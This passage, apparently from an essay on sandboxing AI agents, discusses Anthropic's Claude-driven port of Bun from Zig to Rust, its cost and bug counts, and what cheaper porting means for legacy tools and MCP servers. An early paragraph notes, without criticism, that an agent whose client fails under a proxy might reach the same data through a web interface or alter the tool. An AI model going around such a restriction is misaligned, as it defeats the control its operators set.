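Google could name the six plug-ins that mattered most in Chrome and track their decline. An agent vendor has no such list, because its customers run private scripts it will never see and the agent writes new programs as it works. The vendor can't test all of these before release, which makes exemptions and reruns more attractive than they were for browsers.

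Agents can also adapt in ways that old programs couldn't. If a database client fails because it doesn't use the proxy, the agent may be able to write a script that reaches the same data through a web interface. The agent could also change the tool itself, which would weaken the oldest argument for delay, that rewriting existing code takes too much work.

The best-documented example of such a rewrite comes from Anthropic's staff. Claude Code runs on Bun, a JavaScript runtime that Anthropic bought in December 2025. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how Sumner used Claude to port Bun's 535,496 lines of Zig, excluding comments, to Rust, a language that prevents many memory errors. About 64 copies of Claude worked at a time, with separate copies reviewing each change, and Sumner merged the result after 11 days. The work would have cost about $165,000 at the model's public price,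 or 31 cents a line. Sumner estimates that three engineers who knew the code would have needed a year.

The port introduced 19 known regressions, all since fixed, and the new version fixes 128 bugs from the old one. These figures come from Sumner, whose project also advertises his employer's model. Willison (2026) independently found the names of Bun's Rust files inside the Claude Code program on his computer, so Anthropic was already shipping the new version. He did not verify the cost or the number of bugs.

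Mitchell Hashimoto, a programmer quoted by Willison, concludes from Bun's port that projects are increasingly free to change programming languages. This could soon matter for MCP servers that would need a rewrite to run under WebAssembly's tighter limits. At Bun's price per line, porting a 2,000-line server would cost about $600. The actual cost could be much higher or lower, since even a small project needs someone to set up the work and check the result.

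Bun had two advantages over many old tools when Sumner ported it. Its tests contain more than a million checks and are written in TypeScript, so he could run the same tests on the old and new versions. The new version was also supposed to behave exactly like the old one. Sumner did the port for memory safety, and it put no new limits on what Bun can access. A port to a sandbox changes behaviour on purpose, because the program must cope when the system refuses a file or a connection, and few old tools have tests for that.

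Someone also has to accept the new code, release it and take responsibility for it. Sumner could merge a million lines because he runs the project. An agent could write a similar patch for an abandoned Android app or an unmaintained MCP server, but users would get it only if someone took over the project. Easier porting also wouldn't have persuaded the Android developers who kept targeting old Android versions because they wanted access to their users' contacts.
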